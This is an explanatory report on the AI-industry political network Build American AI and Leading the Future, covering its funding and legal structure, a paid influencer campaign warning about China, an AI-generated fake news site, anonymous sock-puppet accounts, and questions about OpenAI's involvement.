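# Build American AI, Leading the Future and the undisclosed funding of an AI influencer campaign

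## What are Build American AI and Leading the Future?

Build American AI is a US advocacy nonprofit that campaigns for a single national AI policy and for building data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Leading the Future is a political committee that spends money to elect candidates who support the same policy. Both belong to the same network, whose known funding comes mainly from the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. In May 2026, the magazine Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about China. It is hard to establish whose money paid for this, largely because of the nonprofit's legal form.

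### Two legal forms

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE explained in *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Its election ads are therefore legally "independent expenditures", meaning spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate without any campaign's involvement. A super PAC must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. The writer Molly White tracks this spending, and her page on the network, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, lists individual gifts, such as $12.5 million from Marc Andreessen on 22 August 2025.

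A 501(c)(4), named after a paragraph of the US tax code, is a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit. It may lobby without limit and do some election work. Much of what these groups buy is issue advertising, which argues for or against a policy without expressly asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so the public may not learn whose money paid the influencers.

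Dark money is money spent to influence politics or policy without a public record of its original source. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) applies the term to groups that spend on elections, while Citation Needed also applies it to Build American AI, whose advertising is about policy.

### Leading the Future and its affiliates

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025. Its founders announced in a press release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that supporters had already committed more than $100 million. Such pledges do not appear in FEC reports until the money arrives. The release also described how the network would divide its work. Federal and state super PACs would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections, while 501(c)(4) organisations would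 develop policy, score legislators on their records, recruit supporters and run rapid-response campaigns against critics. A nonprofit arm was therefore part of the plan two months before Build American AI appeared in public. The founders chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states.

The network's central aim is federal preemption, meaning a federal AI law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Earlier in 2025 the House passed a version of this, a ten-year moratorium on new state AI regulation, as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The industry argues that a patchwork of state rules would slow AI development and help China catch up.

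Opponents of preemption may still support a federal standard. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that sets safety protocols for the largest AI companies. Bores told CNBC in November 2025 that the country should eventually have a federal standard, and that the dispute was over whether states should have to stop regulating before Congress had solved the problem (reposted by Newsio as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025). Leading the Future had already named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target of the 2026 elections. In May 2026, however, the super PAC endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulating, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Its leaders said their main goal was to elect people in both parties who want the rules to come from Washington.

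Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, lead the super PAC Leading the Future. Moffatt founded and runs Targeted Victory, a digital consulting firm with many Republican clients, and was digital director of a Mitt Romney campaign. Vlasto is a partner at the communications firm Bamberger & Vlasto and previously worked for two New York Democrats, as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which the founders used as a model for the network. Jesse Hunt is Leading the Future's spokesperson, and Nathan Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI.

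Leading the Future raises most of the network's money and passes it on to two other super PACs: Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It sent each of them $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Think Big and American Mission received $10 million each in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, joined late in the cycle to support candidates who favour data centers. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed.

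| Organisation | Legal form | Role | Independent expenditures, 2026 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Raises money and funds the affiliates | Almost none of its own |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic races | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican races | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Candidates who favour data centers | $2.5 million |
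| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Issue advertising and supporter recruitment | None listed |

Think Big spent $8.2 million of its $18.7 million opposing Bores, more than the network spent on any other candidate. The network spent nothing against Republicans.

The party split also lets the network appeal to Democratic and Republican voters in opposite terms. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two of the network's ads. One, from Think Big, praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". American Mission paid for the Gober ad, which did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A voter could easily have watched it without learning that the AI industry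 had an interest in the race.

### What Build American AI does in public

Build American AI is the nonprofit whose job is to argue the industry's case openly. It launched in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future to run issue ads on AI legislation in Congress and the states, as Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Moffatt and Vlasto spoke for the new group at its launch and promised to "expose and challenge" what they called misinformation from ideological groups. A person familiar with the plans told Axios that the group would spend eight figures, or at least $10 million, on advertising by the spring. The figure describes a plan, and nonprofits of this kind file no running public record of issue advertising that could confirm it.

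Within a month, on 24 November 2025, the network announced its first large campaign, a $10 million effort to press Congress for a national AI policy that overrides state laws. It planned television, digital and social media ads, and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. CNBC's report, in the Newsio copy, attributes the campaign to Leading the Future, but the person who spoke for it was Leamer, whose organisation the report describes as the super PAC's "advocacy arm". It is unclear from the two announcements whether the $10 million is the same money as the eight-figure advertising plan or additional to it.

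The timing was at least convenient, and may have been deliberate. Congressional Republicans were looking for a way to put preemption into a must-pass spending bill, and President Trump had called for "one Federal Standard" the week before. On the day of Trump's statement, Leamer posted a photograph from the White House and wrote that the visit was about a national AI framework. The president already supported preemption, but the campaign still had to win votes in Congress.

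In February 2026, Build American AI announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" through online petitions and digital outreach, and that it wanted a million by Memorial Day at the end of May. The group told Axios for *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* that these supporters phone congressional offices, sign petitions and send letters, but do not donate. If that is right, the list of supporters can't be used to identify who finances the organisation.

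The AI policy publication Transformer examined Google's and Meta's advertising data for *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* and found that the ads used to collect sign-ups had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the beginning of March and drawn between 10 million and 12 million views. Transformer concluded that such ads were apparently the main source of the names. If they produced all 500,000, each name cost between $1.00 and $1.20, and one person signed up for every 20 to 24 views. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

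The list's value as evidence of public support depends on what people thought they were joining. Some of the ads asked viewers to help the American AI industry "beat China". Others could be read as appeals for regulation, including one with the line "Congress must act now". Yet the network had never detailed what its national standard would contain. Apart from a privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer could find on the nonprofit's website was a template letter to legislators about removing unnecessary rules. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware". But Carson is an opponent, buying sign-ups through ads is ordinary practice in American advocacy, and most of the names probably belong to real people. Joining only required entering contact details on a web page, so it is impossible to tell from the sign-ups how many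 of those people hold a settled view on federal preemption.

By the summer of 2026, the public argument over AI had shifted towards data centers. In August, Build American AI announced a multimillion-dollar data center campaign that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and pay for advertising, research, press work and local organising, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The group said it had about $50 million in cash on hand. It cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states, and endorsed the approach of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who wants data center companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. Its social media posts were blunter, with one beginning "Data centers are not evil," as quoted by Ecarma (2026) in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*.

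In the same announcement, the nonprofit launched Building the Future, a super PAC that, unlike the nonprofit, must disclose its donors. The group told Axios that it was focusing on issues for the time being rather than particular races. In mid-October, however, Building the Future began running election ads. It and American Mission, another super PAC, spent about $5 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

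Graham lost on 3 November to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". The race was the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general-election contest, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future's other general-election money went mostly to safe seats, where a win is weak evidence that the spending had an effect. On the same night voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those results are a poor test of Build American AI's campaign, which had started in three states less than three months earlier, but they show how unpopular its cause had become. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

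### Timeline, August 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Leading the Future launches and announces more than $100 million in commitments. |
| October 2025 | Build American AI launches as its issue-advertising arm. |
| 24 November 2025 | The network announces the $10 million preemption campaign. |
| February 2026 | Build American AI claims more than 500,000 supporters. |
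| April 2026 | Leading the Future puts the total raised with its affiliated groups at more than $140 million. |
| May 2026 | Wired reports on the paid influencer campaign. |
| June 2026 | Bores loses the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. |
| August 2026 | Build American AI announces its data center campaign and the super PAC Building the Future. |
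| Mid-October 2026 | Building the Future begins to run election ads. |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections; Graham loses in South Carolina. |
| Early December 2026 | Citation Needed lists Build American AI's funding as undisclosed. |

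## What was the influencer campaign, and who ran it?

Build American AI used a marketing agency called SM4 to recruit social media creators, first to praise American AI and later to warn about China. Taylor Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics, reported this in Wired in early May 2026, and other publications have since quoted and summarised the findings.

The story came out because SM4 invited Lorenz herself to take part. According to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, several other creators who had received similar offers then confirmed the details to Wired. Because Wired had a direct offer, the campaign's own documents and confirmation from more than one recipient, there is little reason to doubt that the campaign took place.

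### What the campaign wanted creators to say

The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, creators added praise for American AI to their usual posts about family routines or getting organised. In early April, Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said in an Instagram video that AI keeps her organised and that it was important to "keep building it here in the US". Around the same time, Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and create jobs.

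The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered creators fees such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 staffer told Wired that the client wanted "a push to mention China and America", and that the aim was to shift public debate subtly, so that Americans would see Chinese progress in AI as a danger to their safety and well-being. Build American AI supplied sample lines. One began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", warned that China could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ended "I'm Team USA!!!" The agencies suggested that creators talk about AI while cooking or looking after their children.

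The words "I just learned" present a line from the client as the creator's own discovery. Viewers can usually guess who paid for an ordinary advertisement because it promotes a product. These sample lines mention no product, company or bill, so viewers would have had few clues about who paid for them. The lines also don't explain how winning a technology race would give China a family's personal data.

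In its briefing document for influencers, Build American AI said that it wanted to "extend beyond left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and recruit left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. The first phase had evidently concentrated on women with left-leaning audiences. Build American AI likely wanted left-leaning creators because their followers would trust them more than a group with close ties to Republican consultants. The Tech Oversight Project pointed out that a Republican operative answered Wired's request for comment on the left-leaning content. The network also tailored its election ads to their audiences, as in the contrasting "MAGA" ads that Koltai compared.

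Some creators turned down the offer. They told Wired they were uncomfortable with the focus on China and with turning lifestyle posts into political messages, according to IBTimes UK.

### The chain from donor to viewer

Five links connected the money to the audience, and each could know something different about who was paying.

| Link | Part in the campaign | What this link could know about the money |
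|---|---|---|
| Donors | Gave to Build American AI, directly or through another organisation | Their own gifts, though not necessarily how the nonprofit would spend them |
| Build American AI | Supplied the brief and the sample lines | The names of those who gave to it directly |
| SM4 | Approached creators and offered fees | The name of its client; it had no need to know the client's donors |
| Creators | Published the posts | The nonprofit's name, if they saw the brief, and whatever was public about the super PAC's donors |
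| Viewers | Watched the posts | That someone had paid |

The nonprofit did not need to tell the agency who its donors were, and the creators did not tell viewers about the nonprofit. Linke and Madson both labeled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who the advertisements were for, and neither replied to Wired. If the labels had said "paid for by Build American AI", viewers could have looked the group up and found its connection to Leading the Future, but not a list of its own donors.

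The number of creators who took part and the campaign's total cost are unknown. The $5,000 was an offer for one video, and SM4's fee is not public. AI-generated websites give figures for the campaign that no reporting supports.

The nonprofit's sign-up ads were much easier to price, because Google and Meta publish data on the political ads they sell. When an agency pays a creator, neither company sells an ad, so the payment does not appear in that data. The $500,000 to $600,000 that Transformer calculated for the sign-up ads would have bought 100 to 120 TikTok videos at $5,000 each. This comparison illustrates the prices but does not estimate what Build American AI spent.

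SM4 may not have been the only agency. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), published in November, Philip Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles about AI. The agency was apparently Urban Legend, which works with right-wing influencers and pays for results such as clicks and sign-ups. It counts these by sending readers through a tracking address before they reach the article. Dowdell found the campaigns by looking for posts whose links used these addresses.

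One of the posts was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. This suggests that the group had a second channel, aimed at the opposite political audience, and shows that a creator could easily name the sponsor. But one post isn't enough to connect the nonprofit to all 80 influencers. Urban Legend has many clients, and its AI campaigns often claimed that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were too "woke". A network that depends on money from OpenAI's president would have had little reason to pay for that message. Urban Legend declined to comment.

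### Who gave the agency its instructions?

Wired described SM4 as running the campaign on behalf of Build American AI. Lorenz later added that the agency carrying out the campaign had said it "reported directly to Vlasto", according to Transformer's June article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. If the agency was right, the nonprofit was not running the campaign on its own, because its contractor reported to Vlasto, the super PAC's co-leader.

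This evidence is second-hand, because a journalist is relaying an agency's account of whom it reported to, but it fits the network's description of itself. Jesse Hunt, the super PAC's spokesperson, told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions about "candidates, policy or operations". Hunt was rebutting the suggestion that OpenAI had a say, which OpenAI also denies, and the statement did not address the payments to creators. However, the network's operations presumably include an influencer campaign.

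### How critics reacted

In the Tech Oversight Project's response on 4 May, its executive director, Sacha Haworth, said that running "sketchy ads without disclosing the source" showed the industry's disdain for ordinary people. She took the campaign as a sign that technology companies were desperate about public opinion. The group's release called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which is too strong for the two posts that Wired described in detail, because their creators disclosed that they were advertising but did not name the advertiser.

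An academic interviewed by Wired made a narrower complaint. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the academic said hidden advertising does harm because people may believe they are watching independent content. Supporters of American AI development reply that competition with China is real and that the US must invest heavily to stay ahead. They may well be right about China, but their reply defends the campaign's message and doesn't answer the complaint about hiding its source.

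Chinese state media also cited Lorenz's reporting. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, 10 June 2026) used it to argue that the United States "hypes" a Chinese AI threat. The outlet belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But secretly paying creators to voice fear of China made it easier to dismiss American concerns, even sincere ones, as paid for.

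### The Acutus news site

The influencer campaign was one of three episodes in spring 2026 that raised questions about what contractors were doing for the network. In the other two, the network blamed an outside vendor.

In April, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted his comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen claimed to write for The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no connection to Wired. The email came from a generic address, already included the article's full title and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic. On 24 April, the group's Tyler Johnston alleged in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that AI had produced nearly everything on the site, including its reporters, and that Leading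 the Future appeared to be funding it.

The evidence for the first accusation is strong. Acutus had published 94 articles since its launch on 29 December 2025, without bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested that AI was used to write articles. It included an editing form, which any visitor could inspect, with a "Generate Story Draft" button and a box for questions that the "AI interviewer" should ask.

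The site had also left its editing records open to the public. Typically, 44 seconds passed between the first and last corrections to an article, and someone published it 10 seconds later. Forty-two articles were published while the automated reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

The second accusation was an inference from business relationships. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes is president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, and one Acutus article quoted him. Novus lists Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, as a client. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes how former Targeted Victory staff are prominent in the wider campaign against AI laws.

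None of these steps includes a record of anyone paying for an article. Only about 15% of the site's output was about AI. Johnston thought more than a third of all the articles read like paid advocacy, for causes that included drug makers, cryptocurrency and several Republican Senate campaigns. The site looks more like a service that a public relations firm ran for many clients than one a super PAC built for itself. Johnston qualified the conclusion with "If I'm right", and Landymore, in *Pressing Matter*, called the apparent links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising".

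In a statement on X, which Obsolete quotes in full, Leading the Future said that it had not known about Acutus before the article appeared, that a third-party vendor seemed to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Despite the denial, the network strengthened the weakest part of Johnston's case by acknowledging that one of its contractors had apparently used the site. It did not name the contractor or say which articles were involved. The Tech Oversight Project's claim that the super PAC "was behind" the site goes further than either the evidence or the statement supports.

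Acutus probably changed few minds. It had almost no readers even before the exposure and published nothing new afterwards, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). It did more harm to the people it dealt with directly. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with people he believed were a group of independent journalists. An Acutus article named the clients of AI safety advocate John Sherman's video production firm and reported that Acutus had asked each one whether they intended to keep working with the firm.

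### The anonymous X accounts

In early June, Lorenz and the Midas Project connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to take opposite sides in the argument about AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, whom their opponents call doomers. "John Doomer" posed as a doomer. Accounts like these, in which a hidden operator speaks through an invented person, are called sock puppets.

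The accusation was serious because of what "John Doomer" posted. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, one post showed an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". Others compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centers' cooling. Obsolete noted that figures associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman. If a contractor of the network was writing the posts, the network's side was adding to the extremism it complained about.

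The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* described the posts as "false-flag calls for violence". The rifle post can be read that way, but the one about dryer lint looks more like parody. The group also reported that the anonymous accounts used images of people with Down syndrome to mock critics of the industry, and that almost the only people sharing the accounts' content were affiliates of the super PAC. It named Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon among those sharing it. This is weak evidence that they controlled the accounts, since people often share posts without knowing who runs the account.

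Within days of 1 June, Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" it had hired was behind multiple accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed, Transformer reported. The admission does not establish whether anyone at the nonprofit approved the posts or read them before they appeared.

Plagiarism Today, writing about Acutus, said that such denials may be damage control but may also be true, because super PACs, consultants and public relations firms keep funders at a distance from the work. That distance was a weaker excuse when the X accounts came to light, because the network had known for more than a month that a vendor had apparently used fake journalists on its behalf, and so had good reason to check on its other contractors. The excuse is weakest for the influencer campaign, because Build American AI itself supplied the brief and the sample lines.

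## Who directs Build American AI, and do OpenAI or Palantir have a say?

Transformer found that company filings list Jill Barclay as president of Build American AI, rather than Nathan Leamer or either of the strategists who run Leading the Future. Leamer, the nonprofit's executive director, runs its campaigns and speaks for them in public.

### Shared people, separate addresses

Barclay used to be a managing director at Targeted Victory, Zac Moffatt's consulting firm, and Leamer was its vice president of public affairs. By late 2025 Moffatt had become a global chair at Stagwell, Targeted Victory's parent company. Of the two organisations' four leaders, only Josh Vlasto, the Democrat, did not come from Targeted Victory. Barclay was also treasurer of America Forward Now, which funded a group that attacked politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency and reportedly had money from Andreessen Horowitz.

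Barclay and Leamer were already connected through another nonprofit. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that Leamer's earlier organisation, the Digital First Project, was not a separate legal entity. Leamer said it was a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that a vice president of the consulting firm Targeted Victory set up in 2022. Barclay is American Resolve's secretary. The group paid Targeted Victory $200,405 of the $266,405 it spent in 2022 (75%) and $344,038 of $399,473 in 2023 (86%). This doesn't prove that Build American AI works the same way, but it shows that Leamer has previously led a project whose public name didn't indicate which consulting firm received most of the money.

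| | Leading the Future | Build American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it day to day | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Nathan Leamer |
| Officer named in filings | Britney Gonzalez, treasurer | Jill Barclay, president |
| Address | Henderson, Nevada | A post office box in Seattle |
| Who has spoken for it | Moffatt, Vlasto and Jesse Hunt | Leamer, Moffatt, Vlasto and Hunt |
| Known contractors | Prusik Partners, Crosby Ottenhoff Group, Schoen Survey Research, Wiley Rein | SM4 and an unnamed "outside vendor" |

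Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the super PAC's contractors from 15 August to 31 December 2025. Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, received about $386,000 of the $539,000 the super PAC spent on its own operations, under headings such as management consulting and legal fees. Almost all the rest went to a compliance firm, a pollster and a law firm. Neither Targeted Victory nor Vlasto's firm appears in the report, so the super PAC did not pay its leaders' own firms directly in that period.

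Build American AI publishes no such list. Journalists identified the two contractors in the table, and the nonprofit and the super PAC could share other contractors without outsiders knowing.

### What "affiliated" means

Journalists usually call the nonprofit an affiliate of Leading the Future, but the word has a narrower meaning in federal election law. Political committees are affiliated if the same person or group established, finances, maintains or controls them. Affiliated committees share a single set of contribution limits, so a donor can't exceed the maximum by giving to several committees that are effectively one. Affiliation changes little for super PACs, which may accept gifts of any size. The definition doesn't cover a nonprofit that is not a political committee.

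In its accounts, Leading the Future also treated Build American AI as an outside organization. The super PAC reported zero transfers to affiliated committees on its FEC form and listed its payments to Think Big and American Mission as contributions to other political committees. It listed its payment to Build American AI under "other disbursements" and gave the purpose as "donation".

That doesn't settle who controls Build American AI. A nonprofit has no owners, and its board of directors normally appoints and can dismiss the president. Transformer's account of the company filings names no directors. A large funder has no legal right to give orders, but it can stop paying, and a nonprofit that depends on one funder will usually take its wishes into account. Build American AI and Leading the Future may also legally plan together, because the ban on coordinating with candidates doesn't stop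 a super PAC from agreeing a message with a nonprofit.

The evidence suggests that Moffatt and Vlasto direct Build American AI, though Barclay may hold the senior office there. The clearest statement comes from the network itself. In a reply about Leading the Future, its affiliated nonprofits and its super PACs, Hunt asserted that Moffatt and Vlasto make every decision. This matches SM4's reported claim that the agency answered directly to Vlasto.

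### What Leamer told Transformer

When Transformer asked Leamer who the donors to Build American AI, American Resolve and the Digital First Project were, he did not supply a list. He replied that Transformer's own funders were committed to an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. Transformer publishes its donors, so readers who share Leamer's suspicion can take them into account, but the most important evidence about OpenAI comes from Leamer himself.

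On 3 May 2026, within days of Wired's report on the influencers, Leamer texted Transformer that "for this project" he was "funded by four separate entities", and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He did not identify the other three. The published quotation has an ellipsis between the two statements.

Transformer later asked Leamer how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and OpenAI's Chris Lehane divided the work. Leamer answered that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. He added, "They run LTF [Leading the Future] which funds my crew BAAI [Build American AI]."

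According to these messages, OpenAI was a funder, the funders had some influence, and the money reached the nonprofit through the super PAC.

Both organisations rejected the first. Hunt said that neither Leading the Future nor any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit had ever received funding from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had "donated to or been involved with Build American AI". In the reply Transformer quoted, Hunt did not dispute that Leamer had sent the messages.

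OpenAI's denial covers both the company and the Brockmans, but it concerns only gifts to the nonprofit. The super PAC received the Brockmans' gifts on 12 September 2025, four weeks before its first recorded payment to Build American AI. Some of their money could have reached the nonprofit through the super PAC without making the denial false.

### Was OpenAI really a funder?

Leamer may have been careless. He was writing text messages, and he may have known about the funders' role only second-hand, since by his own account they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto. But carelessness is harder to believe because he directs the organisation and was describing who pays for it, and he used the phrase "corporate funders" again in a later message.

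He may instead have used the company's name for its president's gift, as people often do. The day after the super PAC's launch, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) listed OpenAI itself among the backers. FEC reports also contribute to this, because they list each donor's employer. OpenAI appears in Leading the Future's 2025 report only as Greg Brockman's employer. The phrase "corporate funders" was accurate for some of the others, because the report records gifts from the AI search company Perplexity and from an Andreessen Horowitz company, though it attributes the latter's gifts to the two founders.

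This is the most likely explanation. It fits both messages, since Brockman's money would have gone to the super PAC, which then funded Leamer's "crew". It also means that Hunt and OpenAI were telling the truth about the company's money. Leamer's figure of four doesn't help much, because he could have been leaving out any of the five early backers: Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

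Outsiders still cannot rule out that OpenAI secretly paid the nonprofit, which would have been legal and would not have appeared in any FEC report. But the only evidence for a payment is Leamer's texts, which can be explained in other ways. When OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for more regulation, Lehane told staff that OpenAI would not do the same. According to Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, he said the company doesn't give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wants to keep control of its political spending. A secret gift would have been reckless, because it would have contradicted that policy and several specific denials when OpenAI's staff were already angry about the super PAC.

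Leamer's second claim, that the funders "have a say", could be true even if OpenAI never paid anything. It is also compatible with Hunt's reply, because the people who make the final decision may still consult the funders. Brockman evidently did not get everything he wanted. In a May interview, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

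Another test of influence is whether the network's positions followed OpenAI's, and in spring 2026 they seemed to. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and its employees objected. The company then dropped its support and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI later endorsed SB 315 too, as Transformer reported, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite its spending against Bores. Both endorsements moved the network towards OpenAI's position, even though its largest backer, Andreessen Horowitz, also backs the American Innovators Network, which had opposed both bills.

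However, the nonprofit endorsed SB 315 only after the bill had passed, when doing so carried little political risk. Voters were also turning against unregulated AI, which gave any political operation a reason to soften its language. And the network kept funding candidates who opposed strict rules. The shift is consistent with OpenAI having a say, but it could easily have happened without OpenAI's influence.

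### Chris Lehane's part in the founding

OpenAI's closest documented connection to the network is Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer and a former lawyer in the Clinton White House. He, Brockman and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, took part in early conversations in 2025 about the need to shape industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Obsolete. Transformer reported that Lehane was also one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI.

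That last detail appears to conflict with OpenAI's denial. Its spokesperson said the company had not "been involved with" Build American AI, but said in the same reply that the founders had consulted Lehane while setting up "the PAC". If Lehane also advised on creating the nonprofit, OpenAI's statement is accurate only if it refers to the period after the launch, or if Lehane was acting for himself. OpenAI has not said publicly which it meant.

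Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead the super PAC. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. That doesn't confirm the claim, but it is plausible. Lehane had effectively created Fairshake, a super PAC whose main spokesman was Vlasto, while working with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who described this history, said that the two men worked closely together at Fairshake and that Leading the Future closely resembles what Lehane helped to build. Calvin's group campaigns for AI regulation and opposes the network.

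The nonprofit also has a forerunner in crypto, a 501(c)(4) that Coinbase created called Stand With Crypto. It graded candidates, recruited supporters to write to Congress and often worked alongside Fairshake. Transformer noted that Lehane often gets credit for designing this combination. Build American AI has followed the model with its list of supporters and a questionnaire for candidates. But political consultants freely copy successful methods, so the resemblance doesn't show that Lehane gave instructions after the launch.

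Lehane says he is "not involved" in the super PAC's operations and has given it no feedback since it launched. He told Wired that he wanted to let the group "be their own independent outside thing" and that he had advised Brockman on political spending only in general terms. He told another outlet, WP Intelligence, that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

His critics doubt that the separation is real. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that as he understood it, Leading the Future would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could end it. Page asked anyone who knew better to correct him, and Obsolete noted that nobody did. That silence is weak evidence, because people ignore challenges on social media for many reasons. The record supports Page's first claim much better than his second, since Lehane helped start the network but no published evidence shows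 him directing it in 2026.

### The argument over "personal capacity"

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as given "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company". OpenAI said that it neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations", and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also called on groups that campaign about AI not to use astroturfing, which means paying for a campaign that looks like a spontaneous popular movement. Build American AI's admission about the anonymous X accounts came within days.

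OpenAI applies the same principle to everyone who works there. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* discusses a passage in which the company says that employees may donate to political groups or advise them, but speak for themselves when they do. This is the best argument in the company's favour, because an employer that decided which causes its staff could support would have a great deal of power over their politics. Several OpenAI researchers later gave money to a super PAC that opposes Brockman's, and nobody supposes that their gifts expressed the company's opinion.

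OpenAI and Leading the Future have also disagreed openly. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it was a mistake to equate the super PAC with OpenAI's global affairs team, because the two had "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, also defended the distinction between the company and its leaders, but admitted that he did not expect to persuade his critic.

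The objection is that a president is not an ordinary employee. Theodore Schleifer, who covers political donors for The New York Times, wrote that the point of giving in a personal capacity is that "you can have it both ways". The company can benefit from the gift but disown it if it becomes embarrassing. Brockman himself had blurred the line between personal and company giving in February, when he told Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's mission.

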